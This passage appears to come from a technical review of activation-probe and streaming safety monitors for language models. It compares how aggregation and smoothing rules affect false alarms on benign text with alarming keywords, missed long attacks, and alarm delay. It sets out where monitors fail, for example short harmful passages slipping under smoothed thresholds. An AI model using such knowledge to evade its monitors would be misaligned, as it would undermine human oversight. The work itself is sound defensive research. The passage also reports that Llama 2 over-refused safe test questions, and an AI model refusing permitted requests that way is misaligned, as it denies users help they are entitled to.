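Because context influences the scores, a word can also affect scores other than its own. In their token plots, He and colleagues smooth the logits by adding 0.1 times the new logit to 0.9 times the previous smoothed score. Starting from a background of −4, a single token would need a logit of 36 to raise the smoothed score to 0. If each token from the start of the word onward has a logit of 6, the smoothed score passes 0 at the fifth token. "Neo-Ebola" therefore probably set off the alarm in combination with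 nearby words. "Ebola-X" comes just before it, and "virus" comes later in the request.

Probes sometimes give high scores to words that aren't alarming. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) lists the words that score highest on probes for different kinds of harm. Many of the words are relevant, but the lists also include "say", "top" and "stopped". The study suggests the probes may pick up patterns of usage in the training data as well as harm.

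Even probes that take no maximum over tokens can rely on keywords. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activation of a prompt's last token. These probes flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on held-out prompts from the training datasets. The probes had also learned the usual phrasing of attacks. When a language model replaced the harmful content of attack prompts but kept the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread, the probes recognised only 8–37% of the altered prompts as benign. In a follow-up on two of the datasets, rewording the altered prompts raised that figure to 83–100%.

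When Wang, Wei and colleagues had the language models themselves classify prompts as safe or unsafe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The models therefore probably contain some information about the distinction, but this doesn't prove that a linear probe could find it in one activation.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested this more directly with pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one harmful and one legitimate. Probes trained on broad collections of harmful and harmless prompts reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar collections, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 such pairs. Classifiers trained on some of the pairs and tested on the others reached 0.980 to 0.995 on the three models Schwarz tried, so the activations contained a usable difference that the broadly trained probes had missed.

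Two details weaken the conclusion. First, the broadly trained probes took the highest value of each number in the activation across tokens, while the classifiers trained on pairs used only the last token of the request, so the comparison changed both the training data and the way tokens were combined. Second, classifiers that saw only the text reached about 0.95 after training on the pairs, so much of the difference was visible in the wording, and the classifiers may have used that instead of the user's purpose.

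### Data or aggregation

He and colleagues argue against aggregation on the grounds that false alarms persist despite plenty of benign text from the same fields. This evidence rules out only one other explanation, a simple shortage of such text.

A large training set can still leave out some kinds of harmless request. It can contain thousands of harmless biology questions and none from novelists. A benign example helps correct the probe's response to an alarming word only if that word is among the example's top-scoring tokens, since the gradient depends on those tokens. Schwarz's results fit this explanation, since training on closely matched requests recovered a distinction that broad data had not taught. Cunningham and colleagues also propose targeted synthetic examples to teach the intended boundary.

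Poor labels could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier gives too much weight to keywords, the probe learns to do so too. Training on yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data pipeline gave similar performance, which makes this explanation less likely. However, the comparison did not separately measure performance on benign texts with alarming words.

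The probes of He and colleagues can read the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer, or the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks that add to it. On chemistry, switching from the residual stream to MLP outputs raised log-space AUROC by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 percentage points on three models. Replacing SWiM with their own aggregation method raised it by 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points, so the choice of activation mattered more than the choice of aggregation on two of the three models.

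On biology, by contrast, replacing SWiM's loss with the average of the highest window scores added 12 to 17 points, while the best alternative to the residual stream added 1.5 to 3.6. This is much better evidence against SWiM's loss than the argument by elimination, because the data and labels stayed the same. It still doesn't show that the gain came from fewer false alarms on keywords, since log-space AUROC also rises when a probe catches more attacks.

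Another result suggests that changing the aggregation cannot fully solve the problem. He and colleagues built a test set of harmless prompts around alarming biological terms, and every probe did worse on it than on their ordinary biology tests. A language model that they had fine-tuned to read the whole exchange and answer yes or no showed a comparable drop, even though it takes no maximum over token scores. They conclude that keyword correlations can mislead trained classifiers in general.

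Kramár and colleagues reached a similar view in their work on cyberattacks, finding that broad generalisation required both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. To separate the causes of keyword alarms, researchers would need to train each aggregation rule on the same activations, with and without closely matched benign examples. Schwarz changed the training data and the pooling together, while He and colleagues varied the loss and the activations but kept the benign data fixed.

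## Measured false alarms under different rules

In the closest existing test, Kramár and colleagues compared probes that detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the aggregation rule and kept the activations and nearly all the training data fixed. They also measured errors separately on several kinds of text, so their results show where each rule raises false alarms and what it misses.

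### Six probes on Gemini

The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, called seeds, on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. For each design, they kept the seed with the lowest error on a validation set of short prompts, which included both ordinary benign prompts and attacks. They used the same set to choose a separate threshold for each rule, so none of the thresholds was adjusted for long texts.

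The table shows the results for six probes on four test sets. The long benign prompts are the ones with added code. The multi-turn hard negatives are synthetic conversations about security that resemble the start of a gradual attack but never become malicious.

| Rule in training | Rule in use | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Long attacks missed |
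|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% |
| Attention | Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 87.9% |
| Mean | Maximum of EMA | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | Hard maximum per head | 1.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Hard maximum per head | Hard maximum per head | 0.3% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Rolling windows | Rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% |

EMA stands for exponential moving average, a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight. Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments. The two mean-trained probes are linear, while the other four first pass each activation through a small neural network, so comparisons between these groups don't isolate the effect of the rule.

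Each of the six probes flagged less than 2% of short benign prompts. On long prompts, one probe flagged 44% and another flagged none, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would have little warning of this difference.

### Few false alarms, few attacks caught

The mean and attention probes raised the fewest false alarms on long benign prompts, but they missed most long attacks. The percentages are consistent with the mean probe catching two of 231 long attacks. It also flagged four of the 812 long benign prompts. At these rates, an alarm from the mean probe on a long prompt is only weak evidence of an attack.

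The attention probe caught 28 of the 231 attacks and flagged no benign prompts. Its 0.0% false alarm rate mainly reflects how rarely it raised any alarm at the threshold used. Its scores still separated some attacks from harmless text, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught more.

The overall error that Kramár and colleagues report only partly reflects this failure. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, while the probe trained and run with a hard maximum missed 0.4%. The attention probe still has the lower weighted test error, at 3.5% compared with 5.4%, because false alarms on ordinary traffic carry a large weight.

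The 0.0% false alarm rate, which was the same at a second threshold setting, conflicts with the paper's claim that attention probes overtrigger on long texts. Kramár and colleagues saw the overtriggering when they ran an attention-trained probe with a hard maximum.

The rates for the mean and attention probes also apply only to complete prompts. A live monitor using either rule could raise an alarm early in a text, so its false positive rate could be higher than the table shows.

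### Running a probe with a rule it was not trained on

Both probes that flagged most of the multi-turn hard negatives were trained with a different rule and switched to a maximum afterward. The percentages are consistent with a set of 61 conversations, which would mean that attention-trained probes flagged two conversations when scored with attention weights and 43 when scored with a hard maximum. The probe trained with the hard maximum would have flagged two.

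The mean-trained probe had a similar problem. Its moving average gives half the weight to the newest token, so it smooths very little. If the average is −4, one token with a score of 6 raises it to 1. The probe flagged 46 of the 61 conversations, while the same kind of probe flagged five when it took the mean of the whole text.

But the probe trained with a hard maximum flagged only 4.7% of the short hard negatives, which are the short texts in the study most likely to contain alarming words. That was the lowest rate of any classifier in the study, compared with 10.1% for the attention probe and 17.4% for the attention-trained probe run with a maximum. The set seems to have had only about 149 prompts, so 4.7% and 10.1% correspond to seven and 15 false alarms. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training with a maximum always makes a probe more sensitive to keywords.

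Switching rules sometimes did little harm. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the rolling-window design's own rule with a hard maximum, the probe flagged 1.9% of long benign prompts and 11.5% of the multi-turn conversations, and missed 1.7% of long attacks. These figures are close to those with the original rule, probably because training on ten-token windows already penalises short peaks in benign text much more than training on an average over the whole text does.

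The threshold also explains part of the difference. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison, weighting a missed attack one fiftieth as much as a false alarm on ordinary traffic instead of one tenth, which favours higher thresholds. Each cell in the next table gives the original result, then the result with the new weighting.

| Rule in training and in use | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
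|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, then maximum of EMA | 13.6% → 4.2% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 75.4% → 67.2% | 5.4% → 13.1% |
| Attention, then hard maximum | 44.0% → 3.8% | 0.0% → 2.2% | 70.5% → 24.6% | 2.7% → 16.2% |
| Hard maximum for both | 7.8% → 3.3% | 0.4% → 3.9% | 3.3% → 3.3% | 30.5% → 37.5% |
| Rolling windows for both | 1.2% → 0.4% | 3.0% → 10.0% | 11.5% → 1.6% | 26.3% → 39.4% |

With the stricter setting, the attention-trained probe run with a maximum does about as well on long prompts as the probe trained with a maximum, flagging slightly more benign prompts and missing slightly fewer attacks. The original 44% therefore came largely from a threshold that was too low for long texts, not from useless scores.

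On multi-turn conversations, the attention-trained probe still raises many more false alarms but misses far fewer attacks, so these results can't show which of the two probes better separates attacks from harmless conversations. The mean-trained probe has a more serious problem, because even with the stricter setting it flags two thirds of harmless security conversations and catches only slightly more multi-turn attacks than the attention-trained probe.

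Language models prompted to classify the text also raise false alarms on such conversations, mistaking some legitimate security work for an attack even though they can consider the whole conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 19.7% of the multi-turn hard negatives and 14.1% of the short ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 13.1% and 6.7%, about the same as the selected probe.

### Thresholds from short texts

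A 20-head version of the hard-maximum probe had the highest false positive rate on long benign prompts, even though it was trained with the rule it later used. Its rate rose from 1.1% on short benign prompts to 82.1% on long ones. The stricter setting reduced the rate on long prompts to 23.4%, still far above the rates of the other probes trained and run with the same rule.

A simple model shows how more heads can make long texts harder to handle. Suppose each head gives every token a random value from a normal distribution. The highest of 1,000 values is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 is about 4.8 above it. Each head's maximum is then higher by δ = 1.6 on a long benign text, although nothing in the text is more harmful. With H independent heads, the total score rises by

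H × δ

while the spread of scores among short benign texts, which determines how much room a threshold leaves above the typical score, grows only in proportion to √H:

√H × σ

where σ is the spread of one head's maximum, about 0.35 for 1,000 tokens. The rise relative to the spread is therefore √H × δ/σ, so adding heads increases the risk that a threshold tuned on short texts will be too low for long ones.

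Real heads often respond to the same tokens, and neighbouring tokens have related scores, so the actual effect should be much smaller than the model predicts. The model also can't account for the whole increase. If the smaller probe had ten heads, the default for the rolling-window design, doubling them would raise the ratio by only about 40%.

Among the rolling-window probes, the one with 20 heads flagged only 1.0% of long benign prompts under its own rolling-window rule. With a hard maximum, it flagged 6.5%, and its false positive rate on multi-turn hard negatives rose from 6.6% to 24.6%. Averaging within windows appears to limit how much each extra head can add.

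The random seed used in training also matters more for the hard maximum than for the other rules. The probe trained and run with a hard maximum had a weighted test error of 7.6% with the median seed, 5.4% with the seed chosen on the validation set, and 2.9% with the best of the 100 seeds. The corresponding errors for the selected rolling-window probe were 2.7%, 2.6% and 2.2%. Developers can't know in advance which seed will do best on new texts, and they can't use a validation set of short prompts to find out which seeds will raise false alarms on long ones.

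The choice of seed may also explain differences that look like effects of the threshold. On long benign prompts, the false positive rate of the 20-head rolling-window probe with a hard maximum rose from 6.5% to 19.3% under the stricter setting, but raising the threshold of a fixed probe can't increase its false alarms. Kramár and colleagues choose the seed by validation error, which depends on the weighting, so they must have selected a different seed under the stricter setting. Some of the other changes between the two settings could have the same cause.

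Kramár and colleagues resampled the seeds many times to see how much the choice of seed affected their probe rankings. The selected probe had a lower weighted error than the attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resamples, and than the hard-maximum probe in more than 99.9%. Its error was lower than that of both linear probes in every resample. These percentages are for the total error, not for any single false positive rate.

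The small test sets also make these rates uncertain. Two false alarms in 61 conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 11%, and seven with a rate from about 5% to 22%. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference between 3.3% for the attention probe and 11.5% for the selected probe, but not the difference between 3.3% and 70.5%.

### The maximum on XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions that use alarming vocabulary, 25 for each of ten ways that a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings, as in buying a can of coke. Others use a violent verb with a harmless object, set the violence in a video game, or ask for the definition of a crime. Another 200 questions are unsafe, usually differing from a safe one by only a few words, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

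The test was originally for chatbots that refuse too much. Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in safe settings such as games, usually after recognising the setting. They call this lexical overfitting, meaning too much sensitivity to particular words or phrases. The questions can reveal the same sensitivity in probes. Each is a single sentence, so length can't explain a false alarm.

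Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes for three open-weight models on the last-token activations of harmful and benign prompts. Doda tested the probes on the safe questions and on 900 jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in role play or other misleading text. Taking the same probe's maximum score over all tokens gave very different results from scoring the last token alone.

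| Model | Jailbreaks caught, last token | Jailbreaks caught, maximum | Safe XSTest questions flagged, last token | Safe XSTest questions flagged, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 100% | 23.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 100% | 32.5% | 100% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |

Across the three models, Doda could locate the original harmful request in 279 of the jailbreaks that the last-token rule missed. In every case the probe gave the request a high score, but the score had fallen below the threshold by the end of the prompt. Using the maximum score catches all 279, but it also flags every harmless question, so its alarms don't help distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

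The 100% figure exaggerates the problem for probes designed to score every token, because Doda's probes were not trained on tokens inside a prompt, whose activations can differ systematically from those of last tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the same mismatch reduced accuracy. It also tried directions fitted to the average activation of each text, but scoring these by the maximum over tokens never did better than scoring the last token either. Fitting to averages may therefore not be enough to prepare a probe for maximum scoring.

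Doda also kept the threshold at a probability of 0.5 for both rules. A higher threshold might have prevented false alarms on some of the safe questions, but probably not many. On Llama, the highest token score in a safe question averaged 0.998. In the jailbreaks that the probe missed at the last token, the highest score within the located request also averaged 0.998.

The alarming words may not have caused these false alarms. Doda reports no results for the maximum on plainly harmless prompts, such as a request for a recipe. If the probe gave a high score to a token that appears in every prompt, perhaps one that marks the start of the user's message, it would flag every prompt regardless of vocabulary. The result shows that taking the maximum over positions doesn't work for this particular probe. The last-token rates of 23–36% are better evidence that alarming words cause false alarms. Doda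 also tested a model that tracks how activations change across the prompt, which raised far fewer false alarms.

XSTest is only a rough guide to false alarms in weapons monitoring. Its questions mostly concern everyday violence, crime, discrimination and privacy, while the keyword test by He and colleagues contains biological terms that a scientist might use at work.

### Comparisons without a threshold

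In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for high-stakes probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each probe three times on synthetic conversations and tested it on six outside datasets. They believed the softmax-weighted mean and the maximum of rolling means were new to activation probing. Both maximum-based rules did worse overall than the rules that use the whole text.

The exception was a set of conversations between doctors and patients, where the two maximum-based probes nearly matched the best ones. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that particular words may indicate how high the stakes are in these conversations. If so, maximum-based probes do well where single words are reliable evidence, but their sensitivity to single words causes false alarms elsewhere. The test set had only 86 conversations, though, which is weak support for a general rule.

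*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. It doesn't give a false positive rate for each rule. McKenzie and colleagues consider false positive rates of 20–40% acceptable for a probe that only sends text for further analysis, but not for one whose alarms affect users directly.

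*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) also used AUROC to compare several ways of combining tokens, across 20 domains and on texts of at most 512 tokens. The last token reached an average AUROC of 0.952, the mean over the reply 0.932, the maximum 0.885 and the mean over all tokens 0.853. Whether the mean beat the maximum therefore depended on which tokens it included. None of the texts were long enough for the extreme dilution in the Gemini tests.

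In a second experiment, Kramár and colleagues compared probes on the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. The probes did ordinary tasks, such as classifying news articles and moral judgements, with training and test texts from the same sources. An attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, and one trained with a hard maximum had 0.979. Switching a rolling-window probe to a hard maximum after training lowered its AUROC from 0.979 to 0.976 with ten heads, and from 0.978 to 0.970 with 20. These losses are much smaller than those on Gemini.

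The two experiments are compatible. Unlike the long Gemini prompts, the Gemma texts resembled the training texts. The AUROC also depends only on how a probe ranks texts, so it can't show whether a threshold is too low. If every score in a test set rises by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same while the false positive rate may rise sharply. A developer choosing a rule for a live monitor therefore needs to measure false positive rates at the monitor's threshold, on texts as long as those it will receive.

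### False alarms on scientific requests

Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two separate classifiers, setting the threshold of each of the three so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At these thresholds, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than either classifier. It also stopped more jailbreaks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one.

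All three had the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, so a generally lower threshold can't explain the difference. The probe's false alarms fell more heavily on science. An overall rate of 0.1% can hide a large imbalance of this kind. If one conversation in 200 were about biology and all the false alarms came from those, 20% of biology conversations would set off the alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report how large the difference was, how many requests they tested, or whether particular words caused the alarms. The classifiers are also separate language models with their own training, so they differ from the probe in much more than aggregation. The finding is consistent with alarms from scientific vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the softmax-weighted loss or the alarm rule caused them.

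Their tests of the training method also don't show which method raises the fewest false alarms among scientists, because they measured only how many attacks succeeded at a fixed refusal rate on WildChat. In one test, a loss that gradually changed from ordinary token scores to the highest score so far did worse than SWiM.

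## Averaging scores and counting repeated hits

A monitor that acts on its highest score can still ignore single words if one token can't move the score very far. The monitor can limit each token's effect by averaging neighbouring scores before comparing them with the threshold, or by waiting until several tokens have scored highly. A developer can add either rule to a finished probe without collecting new labels.

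### Two running averages

SWiM, the probe of Cunningham and colleagues, averages the latest 16 logits during training:

s_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

In live use they replace this window mean with an exponential moving average (EMA):

e_t = γz_t + (1 − γ)e_(t−1)

γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.1, the newest logit has a weight of 0.1 in the average, the one before it 0.09, the next 0.081, and so on.

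The switch to the EMA is practical because the monitor then has to store only the previous average. To update a window mean, it has to keep the last 16 logits so that it can drop the oldest one. Sixteen numbers take up very little memory, so the main benefit is probably simpler software. Cunningham and colleagues did not try the EMA in training because the window already worked well there.

The logits in a 16-token window are 7.5 tokens old on average, which is close to the average of 9 tokens for an EMA with a weight of 0.1. But the EMA reacts more strongly to the newest token, which gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 1/16. He and colleagues use both averages in their main experiments, applying an EMA with a weight of 0.1 to the window means, so their monitor still needs the buffer.

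### What remains of a spike

Suppose one token scores h above a steady background. The window mean rises by h/16 and stays there for 16 tokens. The EMA rises by 0.1h at once, then loses a tenth of the remaining rise with each new token. If the monitor applies the EMA to the window means, the rise peaks 15 tokens after the word, at

(h/16) × (1 − 0.9^16) ≈ 0.05h

If the background logit is −4, a single token would need a logit of 60 to raise the window mean to 0, and about 75 to raise the score to 0 after both averages. A logit of 10 corresponds to a probability of 99.995%, so a single token should rarely trigger an alarm after this much smoothing.

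The false alarms that remain, such as the one on the novelist's request, therefore probably come from runs of high scores. Nine consecutive tokens at +6 are enough to lift the doubly smoothed score above 0. The false alarms could also come from benign texts, such as a technical discussion of pathogens, where the background score is already so close to the threshold that a small rise crosses it.

The three invented texts from earlier show how different amounts of smoothing affect the score for a lone token (A), a benign run of 12 high tokens (B) and a harmful passage of 80 moderately high tokens (C). The last column shows how many harmful tokens in C the model has produced when the score reaches a threshold of 1.5.

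| Smoothing | Peak in A (benign) | Peak in B (benign) | Peak in C (harmful) | Harmful tokens before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| EMA, weight 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 16-token mean | −3.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 15 |
| EMA, weight 0.1 | −3.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 24 |
| 16-token mean, then EMA, weight 0.1 | −3.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 33 |
| EMA, weight 0.05 | −3.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 49 |

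Even light smoothing puts text A below the harmful text C, but text B needs more. Under an EMA with a weight of 0.1, B peaks at about 3.2, well above C, and the 16-token mean does no better. The two slowest settings put B below C, but only because B's run is short. A benign run of 15 tokens at +6 would score above C under the combined average, and a run of 18 would do so under the slowest EMA. With more smoothing, it takes a longer benign run to cause a false alarm, but the alarm for real harm also comes later.

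### Tests of smoothing

Cunningham and colleagues found that smoothing reduced successful attacks, with or without the softmax-weighted loss, when every probe refused 0.1% of WildChat. They varied the window length on the same set of about 7,000 attempts to extract information about weapons. Performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and got worse with much longer windows.

The refusal rate was fixed, so the gain means that smoothing allowed a more sensitive threshold without more refusals in ordinary chat. We would expect this if isolated spikes in benign conversations had been forcing the threshold up.

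He et al. tested EMA weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on Llama-3.1-8B. Log-space AUROC fell steadily as the weight rose, in both biology and chemistry, for both SWiM and their own method. They attribute this to a slower average taking more of the text into account. Since 0.1 was the lowest weight they tried, an even slower average might have done better.

Isolated high-scoring tokens can explain little of this improvement, because the monitor had already averaged the logits over 16 tokens. A one-token spike of height h would peak at 0.063h with a weight of 0.7 and at 0.051h with a weight of 0.1. The weight matters much more for a run of high scores, such as the one in Text B, which would peak at 3.5 with a weight of 0.7 and at 1.2 with a weight of 0.1. The result is therefore consistent with runs causing most of the remaining errors, although an overall AUROC can't show which benign texts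 improved.

The two studies varied different kinds of smoothing, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much is best. Cunningham and colleagues changed the window used in training, which also changes what the probe learns, while He and colleagues changed only the average applied afterwards. A long training window spreads the credit for a harmful passage over many neighbouring tokens, including harmless ones. This could make it work less well than a slow average added later, but neither study compared the two directly.

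### Counting harmful tokens

An average can still let one extreme score make up for many low ones. A count can't, because each token adds at most one hit. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) use a count of this kind, called Delay-k, in *From Judgment to Interference*. Their monitor gives each token a probability of harm, c_t, and counts a hit whenever this reaches a threshold θ. It stops the reply at the first token where

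number of hits so far ≥ k

The hits don't have to be next to each other. With k = 1, the rule is the ordinary maximum.

This monitor reads the text a model writes, while SWiM uses the model's activations. It is a separate language model, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 in versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it takes far more compute to run than a probe. The counting rule needs only token scores, so it would also work with a probe.

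As k increased, precision, the share of alarms that were real, rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall, the share of harmful replies caught, fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. About 44% of the replies in the data are harmful, so these figures imply that the false positive rate fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%, a reduction of about nine tenths.

The high precision depends on how common harm is in the data. If harm were as rare as in the earlier example, only about 0.6% of the alarms would be real, even with the largest k.

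Counting also works only if the token scores are good. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to judge complete replies, then applied it to each reply as it grew, using the best k from 1 to 10. It flagged 36.8% of benign replies, compared with 6.7% when it judged only the finished text. Their own monitor of the same size, trained on token labels, flagged 2.3% of benign replies and caught 97.2% of harmful ones. Waiting for several hits did not make up for the mismatch between training on whole replies and judging unfinished ones.

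The monitor's training loss also uses a maximum, in a term that requires the highest-scoring token to look harmful if the whole reply does. Without this term, the largest version flagged 0.7% of benign replies instead of 2.3%, but its recall fell from 97.2% to 92.4%. The smallest version also flagged fewer benign replies and had lower recall. In the middle version, removing this term lowered recall and raised the share of benign replies flagged from 2.1% to 6.5%. Li and colleagues chose k, the number of hits required, on validation data, so differences in k may account for part of these changes.

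A plain count never goes down, so false alarms become more likely as a text gets longer. Suppose, as before, that a monitor makes one independent mistake per 100,000 tokens. With k = 10, the chance of a false alarm in a text of 900,000 tokens is about 41%, compared with 99.99% when a single hit triggers the alarm. In a text twice as long, it rises to 98%. Li and colleagues limited their inputs to 4,096 tokens, where this problem is small. Repeated words are a problem at any length. If the name of a disease scores highly each time, a story that mentions it ten times will trigger the alarm.

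### Requiring hits in a row

A stricter rule counts only consecutive hits and starts again after every low score. An alarm then requires m tokens in a row to reach the threshold τ:

min(s_(t−m+1), …, s_t) ≥ τ

Over a whole text, this still takes the maximum, but of the lowest score in each window. On the invented texts, it does better than any of the averages. With m = 16 and a threshold of 1.5, A and B raise no alarm, and C raises one after 16 harmful tokens.

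The weakness of this rule is that one low score interrupts a run. If every tenth token of text C scored −4, perhaps because it was a comma or an "of", the text would never contain 16 hits in a row, though its 16-token mean would still reach 1.6. A count that allows gaps suits Li and colleagues' monitor better, because their training labels mark only the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence. Even a monitor that reproduced those labels perfectly would seldom produce a long run of hits.

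De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested consecutive hits with linear probes on the activations of three open-weight models. They looked for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, rather than harmful content. Their evaluation protocol, PREWARN, marks the token where the loop begins. It sets the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of healthy replies raises an alarm, then measures how long before or after that token the first alarm comes.

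They compared runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens, each with a threshold that allowed alarms on 5% of healthy validation replies. Longer runs screen out isolated flags, so the threshold could be lower. For the probe on Mistral-7B, the share of loop tokens above the threshold rose from 57% with single tokens to 89% with runs of 16 and 96% with runs of 64. But the alarm could not sound until the run was complete, and this delay roughly offset the benefit of the lower threshold. With runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens, the median first alarm came 108, 110 and 114 tokens after the loop began.

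At a fixed false alarm rate, requiring longer runs made no alarm earlier and delayed alarms by only a few tokens. Longer runs may work less well for harmful content. The loops continue to the end of the reply, often for thousands of tokens, so a monitor can wait for 64 tokens and still catch them, but a harmful passage may end before then.

Some detectors of repetition loops apply similar rules to larger pieces of text. As De Negri and colleagues recount, Xie and colleagues stop a model after two long chunks in a row, or five short ones, look repetitive. Duan and colleagues instead keep a cumulative sum of sentence scores. In its usual form, such a sum is

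C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − c)

where c is a constant that sets how high a score has to be to count as evidence. Low scores reduce the sum gradually, so it forgets old mistakes, but a single comma doesn't erase a long run. With c = 0, the sum peaks at 6 for text A, 72 for B and 160 for C. A benign run of 27 tokens at +6 would overtake C. Duan and colleagues detected 64–76% of loops before the repetition started, at false positive rates of 24–34%, which would be far too high for a monitor that interrupts users.

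The number of tokens in a run also depends on how often the probe scores them. In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) train token-level probes on a model's activations to halt or modify unsafe replies. The paper treats the layer, aggregation rule, probing frequency and trigger threshold as parts of one deployment recipe. These choices affect each other. For example, if a probe scores only every fourth token, 16 hits in a row cover at least 61 tokens, so a harmful passage of 40 tokens can't trigger an alarm that requires 16. Scoring less often also makes a lone alarming word less likely to be scored.

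### Later alarms and missed passages

Waiting for more evidence lets more harmful text through. In the table of smoothing rules, the settings slow enough to suppress a lone spike almost completely raise the alarm for text C after 15 to 49 harmful tokens. A passage of the same strength must be roughly that long for the monitor to catch it at all. If a passage at +2 ends after 20 tokens, an EMA with a weight of 0.1 peaks at about 1.3 and never reaches the threshold of 1.5. An answer that names a single ingredient or temperature could be that short.

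The delay matters less for long harmful replies. Li and colleagues' monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average, and it caught about half of them within the first 10%. Harmful replies in their data average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, since 75 words of an insult do most of the damage, while the opening of a long laboratory procedure may be of little use without the rest.

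Common measures of performance don't capture this delay. Researchers usually calculate a streaming monitor's AUROC from the highest token score in each reply, regardless of where that token appears. De Negri and colleagues took the scores of three probes and set all but the highest score in each reply to the minimum. The AUROC did not change, but the share of alarms that came before the loop fell from 24–43% to 1–2%, and the median first alarm now came more than 2,000 tokens after the loop had begun.

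When they instead shuffled each probe's scores within every reply, the AUROC again stayed the same, while 95–96% of the alarms came before the loop. Neither altered monitor could exist in practice, but together they show that monitors with almost any timing can have the same AUROC. A much simpler rule, which flags only the last token of a reply that has reached the length limit, had an AUROC of 0.9990 on the model Apertus-8B, compared with 0.9994 for a probe. The probe's median alarm came 172 tokens before the loop began, while the rule's came 3,276 tokens after.

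Requiring consecutive hits reveals part of the difference between monitors. When an alarm required four hits in a row, the monitor that kept only its highest score never raised one, and its AUROC dropped to 0.5. The shuffled monitor still looked almost perfect, so even this test reveals little about timing.

The same problem affects the evidence for smoothing. He and colleagues measured log-space AUROC, which depends on how the monitor ranks whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues judged the harmfulness of the complete reply but counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. A slower average can therefore improve both results while letting more harmful text reach the user. A developer choosing a window or weight for live use would also need to mark where the harm begins in each test reply and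 count the harmful tokens before the alarm.

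## Requiring several windows to agree

Smoothing limits how far one token can move the score, but the alarm still depends on a single peak. SC-TopK, a method from He and colleagues, intervenes earlier, while the probe is learning which tokens should score highly. It keeps SWiM's linear probe and 16-token windows but replaces the softmax-weighted loss, aiming to make a harmful prediction depend on several windows instead of one.

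### Averaging the eight highest windows

For each training exchange, Top-K pooling takes the same window scores s_t as SWiM, selects the K highest and averages them. He and colleagues set K to 8 in their main experiments, which gives

S = (sum of the eight highest window scores) / 8

SWiM gives every window its own loss, but here the whole exchange has one loss, the cross-entropy between S and the label y:

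L_TopK = −y ln σ(S) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(S))

Each selected window contributes an eighth of S, so all eight have the same slope:

∂L_TopK/∂s_t = (σ(S) − y) / 8 for the eight selected windows

∂L_TopK/∂s_t = 0 for every other window

If S is 2 in a harmful exchange, a training step pushes each selected window up by 0.119/8, or about 0.015. If S is 2 in a benign exchange, the step pushes each one down by 0.881/8, or about 0.11. He and colleagues expect this to make the probe conservative, because eight windows must score high for S to be high, and S is low only when even the eight highest-scoring windows stay low.

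### Penalising uneven scores on benign text

The other half of the method is segment variance regularization (SegVar), a penalty on uneven window scores. Each window gets a weight that rises with its score:

p_t = σ(s_t / 2)

A window at +6 has a weight of 0.95, and one at −4 has a weight of 0.12. The penalty is the weighted variance of the scores around their weighted mean μ:

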